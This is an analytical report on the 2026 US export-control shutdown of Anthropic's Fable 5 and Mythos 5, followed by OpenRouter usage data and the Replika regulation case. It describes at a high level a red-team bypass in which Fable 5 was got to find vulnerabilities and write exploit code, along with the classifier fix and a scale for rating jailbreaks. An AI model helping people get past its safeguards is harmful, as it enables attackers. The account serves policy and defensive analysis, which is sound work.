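Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the bypass while testing Fable 5 and promptly told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the finding then reached the government almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

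| Date in 2026 (Eastern time) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for showing new frontier models to the government before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the bypass |
| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
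| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| 26 June | The department allows listed US organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Officials and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of 12 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the administration imposed the controls "after begging them for hours to work with us".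 In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company said that officials gave a deadline but no details in the first call, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic clearly did not take Fable 5 down when officials first asked, but it is less clear whether the company also refused to repair it. Anthropic told officials that the finding was minor, which they may well have heard as a refusal, and 90 minutes was almost certainly too little time to train and test a new classifier.

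The two sides also disagree about the release itself. An administration official complained to Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic had known a bypass could happen and had released the model anyway. Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that risk at the launch, and it believes that no company can yet make a model impossible to bypass. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Another source told Axios only that officials knew about the release in advance and did not object.

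### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement took effect immediately. Anthropic could have blocked most connections from abroad, as OpenAI had done for Italy. Foreigners inside the United States were harder to screen out, because a French engineer on a work visa may share a network and a company account with American colleagues.

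Export law can treat such a foreigner's access as a "deemed export". Because the rules do not treat permanent residents as foreign, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's immigration status as well as nationality to comply. It had no reliable way to verify even nationality in real time. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick had also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone.

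The worldwide shutdown was only partly an accident of the letter's wording. Four hours earlier, officials had asked Anthropic to take both models down altogether, and the letter had that effect although it did not order it.

The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick relied partly on a 2018 law that lets the department control emerging technologies, and an export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model. The department had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and using Fable 5 looks much more like using cloud computing than like receiving the model's source code.

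The department's best reply would probably be that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training their own model on them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of doing this. But the deemed-export rule also excludes compiled software, which an engineer can turn back into source code with enough work, so the possibility of copying may not be enough for the rule to apply. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

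Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the rules did not require them to. S&P Global (2026) reported that members of both parties questioned the bureau's approach.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might deploy the models, but he did not explain what for. The National Security Agency (NSA) came closest to making a technical case. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026) reported that the NSA reviewed the vulnerabilities for the White House and concluded that someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails. This is only partly a second opinion, because the NSA had reportedly been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Its reported conclusion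 also does not distinguish between getting the model to do one borderline task and removing all its limits on hacking.

Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. But Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an interest in publicising a favourable verdict, but if its account is accurate, the department's own specialists did not consider the original safeguards weak.

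The bypass also can't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners and had fewer safeguards to bypass. Officials had a separate worry about that model. A few weeks earlier, they had learned that Anthropic had given a version of Mythos to a foreign telecoms company they suspected of links to China, and had threatened export controls. Anthropic says that it cut the company off when asked, and that nobody mentioned Chinese access during the talks about Fable 5.

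Anthropic's evidence about the bypass is more specific than the government's. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also tested whether eight models could reproduce the exploit demonstration, and all of them could, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

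Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, appears to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report at the time. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the vulnerabilities were already public or planted by the researchers, and that Fable 5 had only done what defenders need it to do. Her account calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, though she told *The Atlantic* that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

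Many other specialists agreed with her. An open letter calling for the government to lift the controls had 76 signatures on 15 June, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and nearly 150 a day later. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the NSA. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* noted that the order did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which has similar abilities. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is poor evidence of what Amazon found, though it is good evidence of what security professionals could already do with other models.

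Independent support for the government's technical case is hard to find. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepted that export restrictions on frontier models might sometimes be justified, but criticised the lack of clear rules and questioned the administration's motives. Mike Britton of the security company Abnormal AI approved of giving Mythos only to vetted American organisations, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. His argument supports restricting Mythos 5, which Anthropic was already doing, but not withdrawing Fable 5.

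Anthropic has the stronger argument about the reported bypass, because the models it used for comparison are publicly available and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests. The officials' broader worry is harder to dismiss. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. If those safeguards failed completely, comparisons with Haiku would be irrelevant.

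One small gap is weak evidence that the safeguards would fail completely. Before the release, testers including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards and did not find a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. An independent test in August, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, did not find one either.

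### What customers lost

Amazon announced the withdrawal from its Bedrock platform at 9:26 p.m. Eastern time, about four hours after the letter arrived, according to the timestamp in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). An hour later, the model gateway APIYI (2026) paused Fable 5 because of Amazon's withdrawal. Its customers' software got an error message, and they had to choose a replacement model themselves. APIYI suggested Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6, which were unaffected.

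The State of AI reported that tasks already running on Fable 5 ended in errors and that new requests went to a weaker model. A ServeTheHome writer had been making solid progress on a development project with Fable 5, but the work stopped because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at it (*Anthropic halts access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but this was presumably the number who could have used it. Far fewer can have come to depend on it in three days. GitHub was still rolling the model out gradually, and its business customers could not use it until an administrator switched it on. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some colleagues regretted never having had a chance to try it. Suspending a model that companies had built on for a year would have disrupted much more work.

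Anthropic's foreign employees lost the legal right to use the models. Axios reported that the company felt the effect immediately, because many of its foreign-born staff needed access for their work. Its customers also employ foreigners, and Greenberg Traurig told clients to consider whether they needed internal controls to check the nationality of people using AI. If Anthropic had kept the models running for Americans instead of shutting them down entirely, many of those customers would have had to sort their own staff by immigration status over a weekend.

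### Security teams without Mythos 5

Anthropic gives Mythos to defenders through Project Glasswing so that companies whose software matters to many others can find and repair its weaknesses before attackers do. The programme began in April with 12 American launch partners and added about 40 more US companies. Anthropic then sent the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. Only a small number of partners received Mythos 5 on 9 June, and they lost access three days later. Anthropic's announcement of the shutdown named only the two new models, so some partners may have kept the earlier version of Mythos.

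The open letter objected that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The law professor Peter Swire told Scientific American that banks and other operators of critical infrastructure should be scanning their systems with the best AI available, and that weak infrastructure in allied countries harms US security. Danny Jenkins of the security company ThreatLocker said that criminals ignore export rules.

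These concerns are reasonable, but they are hard to reconcile with the letter's other main argument, that ordinary commercial models can find the same flaws. If that is true, defenders could have used those models for two weeks without losing much. If Mythos 5 is much better, its loss was serious, but so was the risk of someone else getting hold of its abilities. Mythos 5 is probably considerably better at difficult work and no better at the simple tasks in Amazon's report. In that case the order harmed defenders to some extent, but nobody appears to have counted the vulnerabilities that stayed open because of it.

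Fable 5 was a smaller loss to security teams, because its safeguards already blocked much of their work. On launch day, cybersecurity workers had joked about how many basic defensive tasks it refused. They worried more about future models. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". Companies that fear an overnight ban might remove useful abilities before anyone complains.

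### The terms of return

Mythos 5 came back first. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Approving whole organisations removed the need to check each person's nationality, which had made the first letter so hard to obey. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Foreign defenders had to wait longer, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about access for its international partners when the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

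*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick said the controls were lifted because Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

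Anthropic published its own, more detailed promises to give government partners earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, provide staff and computing power for the testing, and quickly tell officials about significant bypasses. Some of this extended existing work, since the company had been cooperating with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years.

Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own apps on 1 July. It was back on Amazon Bedrock the same day (Classmethod, *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

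### The new classifier and its cost

Fable 5's safety classifiers can't tell what a user intends, and a request to find a weakness in a program may come from the program's owner or from an attacker. Anthropic therefore set the classifiers to also block ambiguous requests and some that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The margin was already larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards, which also cover subjects such as biology, were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

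In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique had reached only into this margin. The company nevertheless used the suspension to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 users get a notice when the classifier blocks a request.

The drawback is more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how many more, but even a low error rate can affect many people because almost everyone who asks for help with code is harmless. In a hypothetical case, attackers send 100 requests using the technique and programmers send a million ordinary ones. A classifier that catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would stop 99 requests from attackers and interrupt 10,000 from programmers.

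The 99% figure also overstates the security benefit. The classifier passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Opus's own safeguards may stop some of these requests. But if Anthropic is right that the finding was harmless, the new classifier mostly keeps Fable 5 from providing help that attackers can get elsewhere.

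Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, but doing so did make the model worse for defenders.

Anthropic has since relaxed some of Fable 5's other safeguards. On 7 August it announced an update that reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September and further adjusted the safety measures, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

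Cybersecurity users have had less relief. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* (2026) says they should still expect frequent switches, even though both versions can help with routine security tasks. Opus 4.8 still answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, whereas blocked biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5. The same page suggests that false alarms are more common in cybersecurity than in some other categories. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, but only in the categories where false alarms are rarest, which do not include cybersecurity.

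### A scale for rating bypasses

Part of the dispute arose because the industry had no agreed way to decide how serious a bypass was. Anthropic proposed one on 30 June and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The model for it is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to repair first, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) explains. The draft has four criteria:

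| Criterion | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The bypass significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

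Amazon's finding would score low on capability gain if Anthropic's tests are right. It would probably also score low on ease of weaponisation, since Moussouris described several manual steps. Its discoverability score would have risen within days, as the press began to describe the method.

Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. SecurityBrief UK describes Anthropic's example of a software flaw that is now public. A bypass that revealed the flaw before its disclosure would have helped attackers greatly, but it adds nothing today because scanners and existing models can find the flaw. This is a sensible way to judge a single bypass, but it also means that scores will fall as the industry's models get better at hacking, even if the overall danger is growing.

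The scale would not have settled the argument in June, because officials were worried about what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed, and the scale rates only failures that someone has already found. The companies drafting it also develop or sell the models, so a government might reasonably want someone else to do the scoring. The scale could still have helped by giving both sides specific questions to answer before they argued about a shutdown.

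### Did the changes require a shutdown?

Anthropic did not need to take Fable 5 offline to train a classifier. The August biology update changed the safeguards of a model that was in use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually repair a bypass once they know about it, and they blame slow repairs on the lack of a safe way for researchers to report what they find. In this case Amazon had told Anthropic directly, and the difficulty was that Anthropic did not think the finding was serious.

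Government pressure was probably necessary for this classifier. Anthropic considered the behaviour harmless and knew that its users already found the safeguards too strict, so it had little reason to tighten them further. But the government could have set a deadline of two or three weeks while Fable 5 kept running, much as Italy's Garante could have done with ChatGPT in 2023. An immediate shutdown would have made sense if officials had evidence that attackers were about to cause serious harm with the model, but they have not published any.

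Anthropic's promises of cooperation are harder to attribute to the suspension, because Trump had signed the executive order on early access ten days before the directive, and Anthropic says it had worked with officials on that policy for weeks. The suspension may have led the company to promise more and to do so sooner.

The order may have had more effect on Anthropic's competitors. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the executive order, which is supposed to be voluntary. By the time Fable 5 returned, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

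## Where developers went while Fable 5 was unavailable

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic kept most of its traffic on OpenRouter, a large model gateway. Its models took in about 5% less text there in the last week of June 2026 than in the week of the launch, but about 23% more than in the week before the launch. Over the same two weeks, developers quickly adopted GLM-5.2, a cheap open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had published four days after the order. Nobody seems to have tracked what Fable 5's users used next, so the data can't confirm some commentators' conclusion that developers left Anthropic for Z.ai.

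### What OpenRouter traffic can represent

Like other gateways, OpenRouter lets developers switch models with very little work. By late 2025 it had more than 5 million developers and over 300 models, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025). It also publishes each model's daily usage, which few other companies do. Usage is measured in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one.

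OpenRouter's counts cover neither the whole market nor use of a provider's own API, according to its *AI Model Rankings* (2026). They therefore leave out people who used Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps or through Amazon Bedrock, as well as requests that OpenRouter's customers keep private. OpenRouter is also small. It handled 27 trillion tokens in a week that spring, while China alone was processing about 140 trillion a day, as SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* reports.

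Token counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model or how much they spend. Each company divides text into tokens in its own way, and some models use far more tokens than others for the same job. In one comparison, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 16,000. A developer who moved from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 could more than double their token count without doing any more work.

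OpenRouter's customers are probably unusual too. People who choose a gateway presumably want to be able to switch, so they may well have switched more in June than Anthropic's other customers did.

### Anthropic's traffic in June

*Quantitative Analysis*, an article based on daily OpenRouter figures for 446 models, is the most detailed account of these weeks. It counts only prompts, the text that users and their software send to a model. The last column below is the total multiplied by Anthropic's share.

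| Week in June 2026 | Total (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's volume (trillion tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2–8, before Fable 5 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 |
| 9–15, launch and withdrawal | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 |

Anthropic's share of traffic fell by 3.1 percentage points after the launch week, a relative drop of about 15%. Its volume fell by only about 5% because total traffic grew by 10%. The launch week is also a high baseline, since many people try a new model once to see what it can do.

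The article's figures show that four major companies lost tokens between the launch week and the last week of June, which contradicts its description of Anthropic as the only one that did not share in the growth. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Tencent lost about 0.9 and 0.4 trillion, Anthropic about 0.3 trillion, and Google about 0.2 trillion. OpenAI gained 0.6 trillion, so some developers who wanted a replacement for Fable 5 may have picked another American model.

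In early June, developers were already sending about 63 billion tokens a day to GLM-5.1, an older model in Z.ai's GLM family, according to the article's daily table. Yet the article gives GLM a share of 0% in the first two weeks and concludes that it rose "from zero". The weekly GLM shares match GLM-5.2 alone, so they apparently exclude the older model. With both models included, GLM's weekly volume still rose sixfold in two weeks, from roughly 0.4 trillion tokens in the launch week to 2.3 trillion at the end of the month.

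The article's totals are also too low. The Chinese newspaper National Business Daily calculates weekly totals from OpenRouter's rankings, which count both prompts and answers. Its totals were 36.1 trillion tokens for 1–7 June (宋 (2026), in *中国AI大模型调用量连续6周领跑！全球前5中占4席，DeepSeek稳居第1；Claude跌出前5*) and 44.6 trillion for 8–14 June (宋 (2026), in *18.42万亿Token！中国AI大模型周调用量连续七周领跑*). These are about 50% higher than the article's figures.

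Tokens in the models' answers explain little of the gap, because the two sources nearly agree about individual companies. For the launch week, the newspaper reports 7.7 trillion tokens for DeepSeek and 4.7 trillion for MiniMax, while the article's shares imply 7.1 trillion and 4.5 trillion. The missing traffic must mostly belong to companies that the article did not list. The shares of the eight companies it did list add up to almost exactly 100% in the first two weeks, which can't be right for a gateway with models from dozens of companies.

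The newspaper's total was 46.7 trillion for each of the last two weeks of June (宋, 2026, *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%*). Against these larger totals, Anthropic's share fell from about 13% in the launch week to about 12% afterwards. This estimate is rough because the two sources start their weeks on different days, but the fall is much smaller than 3.1 points.

Some Fable 5 users probably moved to another Anthropic model. 宋 (2026) reported in *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑* that traffic to Claude Opus 4.8 rose by 36% in the first full week of the suspension, to 1.69 trillion tokens. It had risen by only 8% the week before. However, Opus 4.8 was less than three weeks old, and its traffic might have kept growing without the suspension.

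### The order or the new model?

Price would have given developers good reason to try GLM-5.2 even if Fable 5 had stayed online. Z.ai charged $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Opus 4.8 and $50 for Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. On a test of long office projects, GLM-5.2 cost an average of $2.40 per task and Fable 5 cost $31. Fable 5 did the best work, followed by Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2.

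GLM-5.2 was an incomplete substitute in other ways. It accepts only text, and its weights take up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Like DeepSeek's R1, it is too large for most developers to run themselves, but nine hosting companies were already offering it through OpenRouter by 17 June.

The order's effect is hard to isolate because Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to its paying subscribers on 13 June, the day after the order, and published the weights on 16 June. Z.ai had presumably prepared the release well before anyone knew about the order.

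On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable 5, developers sent about 50 billion tokens to GLM-5.1, slightly less than usual. Traffic to the model jumped to 231 billion tokens on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced the open release of GLM-5.2, and reached 345 billion on Wednesday. It was back to normal by Friday. It is unclear why so many requests went to the older model, but the timing of the jump fits the release of GLM-5.2 much better than the order suspending Fable 5.

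MiniMax's M3, another Chinese model, had grown faster without help from a suspension. Released at the start of June, it handled 2.5 trillion tokens in the week of 1–7 June and 4.3 trillion the next week. GLM-5.2 handled about 1.5 trillion in its first week and 2.1 trillion in its second. M3 was cheaper, at $0.30 per million input tokens against $1.40 for GLM-5.2, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, GLM-5.2's growth looks fairly ordinary for a good, cheap model in June 2026.

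M3 doesn't seem to have gained from the shutdown. *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*, a blog post by the coding-tool company Kilo, reported that M3 had been the third most popular model among Kilo's OpenRouter users since the news broke. But across all of OpenRouter, M3's traffic fell by 13% in the first full week of the suspension.

Chinese models had also been gaining for months. Quartz (2026) reported that they had accounted for more than 30% of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter in every week since 8 February, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Across OpenRouter as a whole, use of the Chinese models among the most popular grew by 30% in the week when Anthropic released and withdrew Fable 5, and by 2% in the following week, the first full week without it.

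The shutdown may still have had an effect. Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as an answer to models that "can suddenly become unavailable". Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the order. The shutdown gave the company free publicity and gave developers a reason to read about open-weight models that week. It may have drawn people who had never used Fable 5 to GLM-5.2.

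OpenRouter could measure part of the order's effect from its own records by comparing accounts that used Fable 5 during the three days it was available with similar accounts that used another expensive model, such as Opus 4.8, and had not tried Fable 5. Both groups could get GLM-5.2 on the same day at the same price, but only one had lost a model. If, to use invented figures, the Fable 5 users moved 12% of their tokens to GLM-5.2 and the others moved 9%, the order would account for 3 percentage points of the Fable 5 users' shift.

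People who try a new model within three days of its launch probably try most new models quickly. If the Fable 5 users also took up M3 faster than the other group when it was released, before any suspension, then some of the 3 points would just reflect this habit. Even a careful comparison would not measure the effect of the publicity, which reached both groups.

### Trying, routing and replacing

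Weekly token counts don't show whether developers tried GLM-5.2 for a weekend, sent it some of their regular work, or dropped Anthropic altogether. These outcomes would affect Anthropic very differently.

Much of the early use was probably people trying the model out. Quartz reported that Vercel, which runs another gateway, told CNBC that GLM-5.2's daily tokens grew about 27-fold in its first full week and the number of customers using it grew about 80-fold. The average customer was therefore sending about a third as many tokens as before, as one would expect if many people were testing it lightly.

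Routing is the regular use of several models, with the developer's software sending each request to whichever model suits it. For example, Thomson Reuters announced in August that a model based on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen would take over document-review tasks that had run on Claude, according to *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). Its technology chief argued that companies can get useful results without ever-larger and more expensive models. The change is lasting, but it covers only document review.

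Cases of complete replacement are harder to find. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026, according to 许 in *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*. That was the month of the suspension, but Lindy's chief executive gave cost as the reason, saying the switch would save millions of dollars within months.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that switching must be expensive, because many users keep paying several times the price of an open model for closed models. Some of them may think the closed models are better. Under either explanation, fewer developers would replace a closed model completely than would try an open one or route some requests to it.

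### After Fable 5 returned

Anthropic gained business customers in July, the month Fable 5 came back. Nolan reported that Ramp, an American company that handles other firms' expenses, found 43.5% of businesses were paying Anthropic, up 1.1 percentage points in a month. OpenAI's share rose 0.2 points to 39.7%. The share paying for platforms that host open-weight and Chinese models was 6.1%, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian wrote that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on Anthropic or OpenAI.

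After Fable 5 returned, it made up 6% of the tokens these businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent. It had been on sale for just three days before its withdrawal in June, so the withdrawal probably affected a small part of their work with Claude. Kharazian took the low share as a sign that most businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. Anthropic has since cut the price, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the newest version at $40 per million output tokens.

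On OpenRouter, by contrast, Chinese models handled roughly 60% of American companies' tokens in the same month, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. Another estimate, for the first week of July, was 63%. The highest weekly figure Quartz reported on 7 July was 46%, so the sources may have counted different things.

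The Ramp and OpenRouter figures are compatible, because Ramp counts paying businesses and OpenRouter counts tokens. Share of tokens can also differ from share of spending, because prices vary. OpenRouter's analyst put Chinese open models at 60% to 90% cheaper than the leading American ones. If they cost 75% less and handled 60% of the tokens, they would receive only about 27% of the money.

Developers kept using GLM-5.2 after Fable 5 became available again. According to Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Z.ai's models, led by GLM-5.2, later reached about 570 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter. The figure in late June was about 330 billion. By mid-September GLM-5.2 had dropped out of the ten most used models, but Z.ai's newer GLM 5.3 Flash was fourth.

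The longer series below adds autumn figures from two 2026 Yicai Global articles, *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. The series counts only Chinese models near the top of the rankings, so the true Chinese shares were higher.

| Week in 2026 | Total on OpenRouter (trillion tokens) | Leading Chinese models (trillion tokens) | Share |
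| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 March–5 April | 27 | 13.0 | 48% |
| 1–7 June | 36.1 | 14.2 | 39% |
| 8–14 June | 44.6 | 18.4 | 41% |
| 15–21 June | 46.7 | 18.8 | 40% |
| 22–28 June | 46.7 | 20.4 | 44% |
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 48% |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 53% |

Chinese models' share was higher in early April than at any time during the suspension. It then rose through the summer and autumn, long after Fable 5 was back. Usage of leading American models also recovered, from 4.3 trillion tokens in the last full week of June to 21.8 trillion in September. Most of that came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and no Claude model was in the top ten by then. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter usage may have fallen over those months, but the 19-day suspension in June was probably not the main cause.

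American companies have reasons to use open-weight models even when no American model is suspended. They are much cheaper and easier to adapt, and a company can be surer that nobody is training a competing product on its data, as Nolan points out. The legal technology company Harvey had built its product on closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By late August, with Fable 5 back on sale, Harvey had announced a new model based on the open-weight Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Harvey reported that its new model outperformed Fable 5 on complex legal tasks.

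Chinese models also carry regulatory risk. Western governments have debated restricting them over privacy, cybersecurity, censorship and strategic dependence, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. If a government restricted them, a company that had switched to a Chinese model to avoid another shutdown like June's might have to stop using it too, even if its downloaded copy still worked.

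## Companion chatbots: Replika in 2023 and China's rule of 2026

People attached to a companion chatbot can't switch as easily as developers who lost Fable 5, because they want one particular character that remembers them. Italy's Garante acted against the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023. China's rule of July 2026 left companions for adults legal, but ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed user-made characters from their main apps, and some users grieved. Most research on this kind of grief is about services that companies changed or closed themselves.

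### Why a saved chat is not the companion

Several parts of a system produce the personality that a user experiences in a companion chatbot. The underlying model generates replies based on a written description of the character. A memory system selects passages from earlier conversations and adds them to the model's input. Safety rules block some replies. The company can change any of these parts without telling the user, as the technology outlet ifanr explains in *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026).

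A saved chat history contains only past messages, not the notes a service keeps about a user. Suppose a user mentioned her sister's exams twice in 30,000 messages, and the companion asks about them every June because the old service kept a note. Another service could load all 30,000 messages and still miss those two. Its model would also phrase things differently. According to ifanr, users who rebuilt characters from ByteDance's Doubao app elsewhere noticed changes in voice, reasoning and memory.

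### The Garante's order against Replika

Luka, a San Francisco company, promoted its chatbot Replika as a virtual friend that could improve users' emotional well-being. On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy and to report within 20 days what it had done. The Garante argued that a chatbot that affects people's moods carries extra risks for those who are still growing up or emotionally fragile.

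The regulator's evidence was mostly about children. Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender, but did not check their age. It did not block people who said they were minors, and it could send them sexual replies. The legal grounds resembled those of the ChatGPT order eight weeks later. Luka's privacy notice was inadequate, and the company could not justify its data processing by a contract with the user, because Italian law does not let children make such a contract.

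In June 2023 the Garante suspended the order on several conditions, including an age gate and better privacy information. It fined Luka 5 million euros in April 2025 and found that the company's age checks still had flaws. The order therefore seems to have led Luka to add age checks, but not reliable ones. Nobody appears to have studied the Italians who lost access to Replika.

### The removal of erotic role-play

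The best-known research on Replika is about Luka's removal of erotic role-play from the app, not the Italian order. Luka removed the feature for users everywhere at about the same time as the order. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) reports that roughly half of Replika's users were in romantic relationships with their companion.

The timing suggests a connection with the order, and sexual content was one of the Garante's main complaints. But the order covered only Italy and did not require Luka to take anything away from adults. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters in March 2023 that the change had nothing to do with the Italian ban. She had some reason to play down the regulator's influence, but Luka restored the feature later that month for people who had joined before February, while the order was still in force. The order may have affected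 Luka's timing, but users' grief over the change is not good evidence of the Italian suspension's effects.

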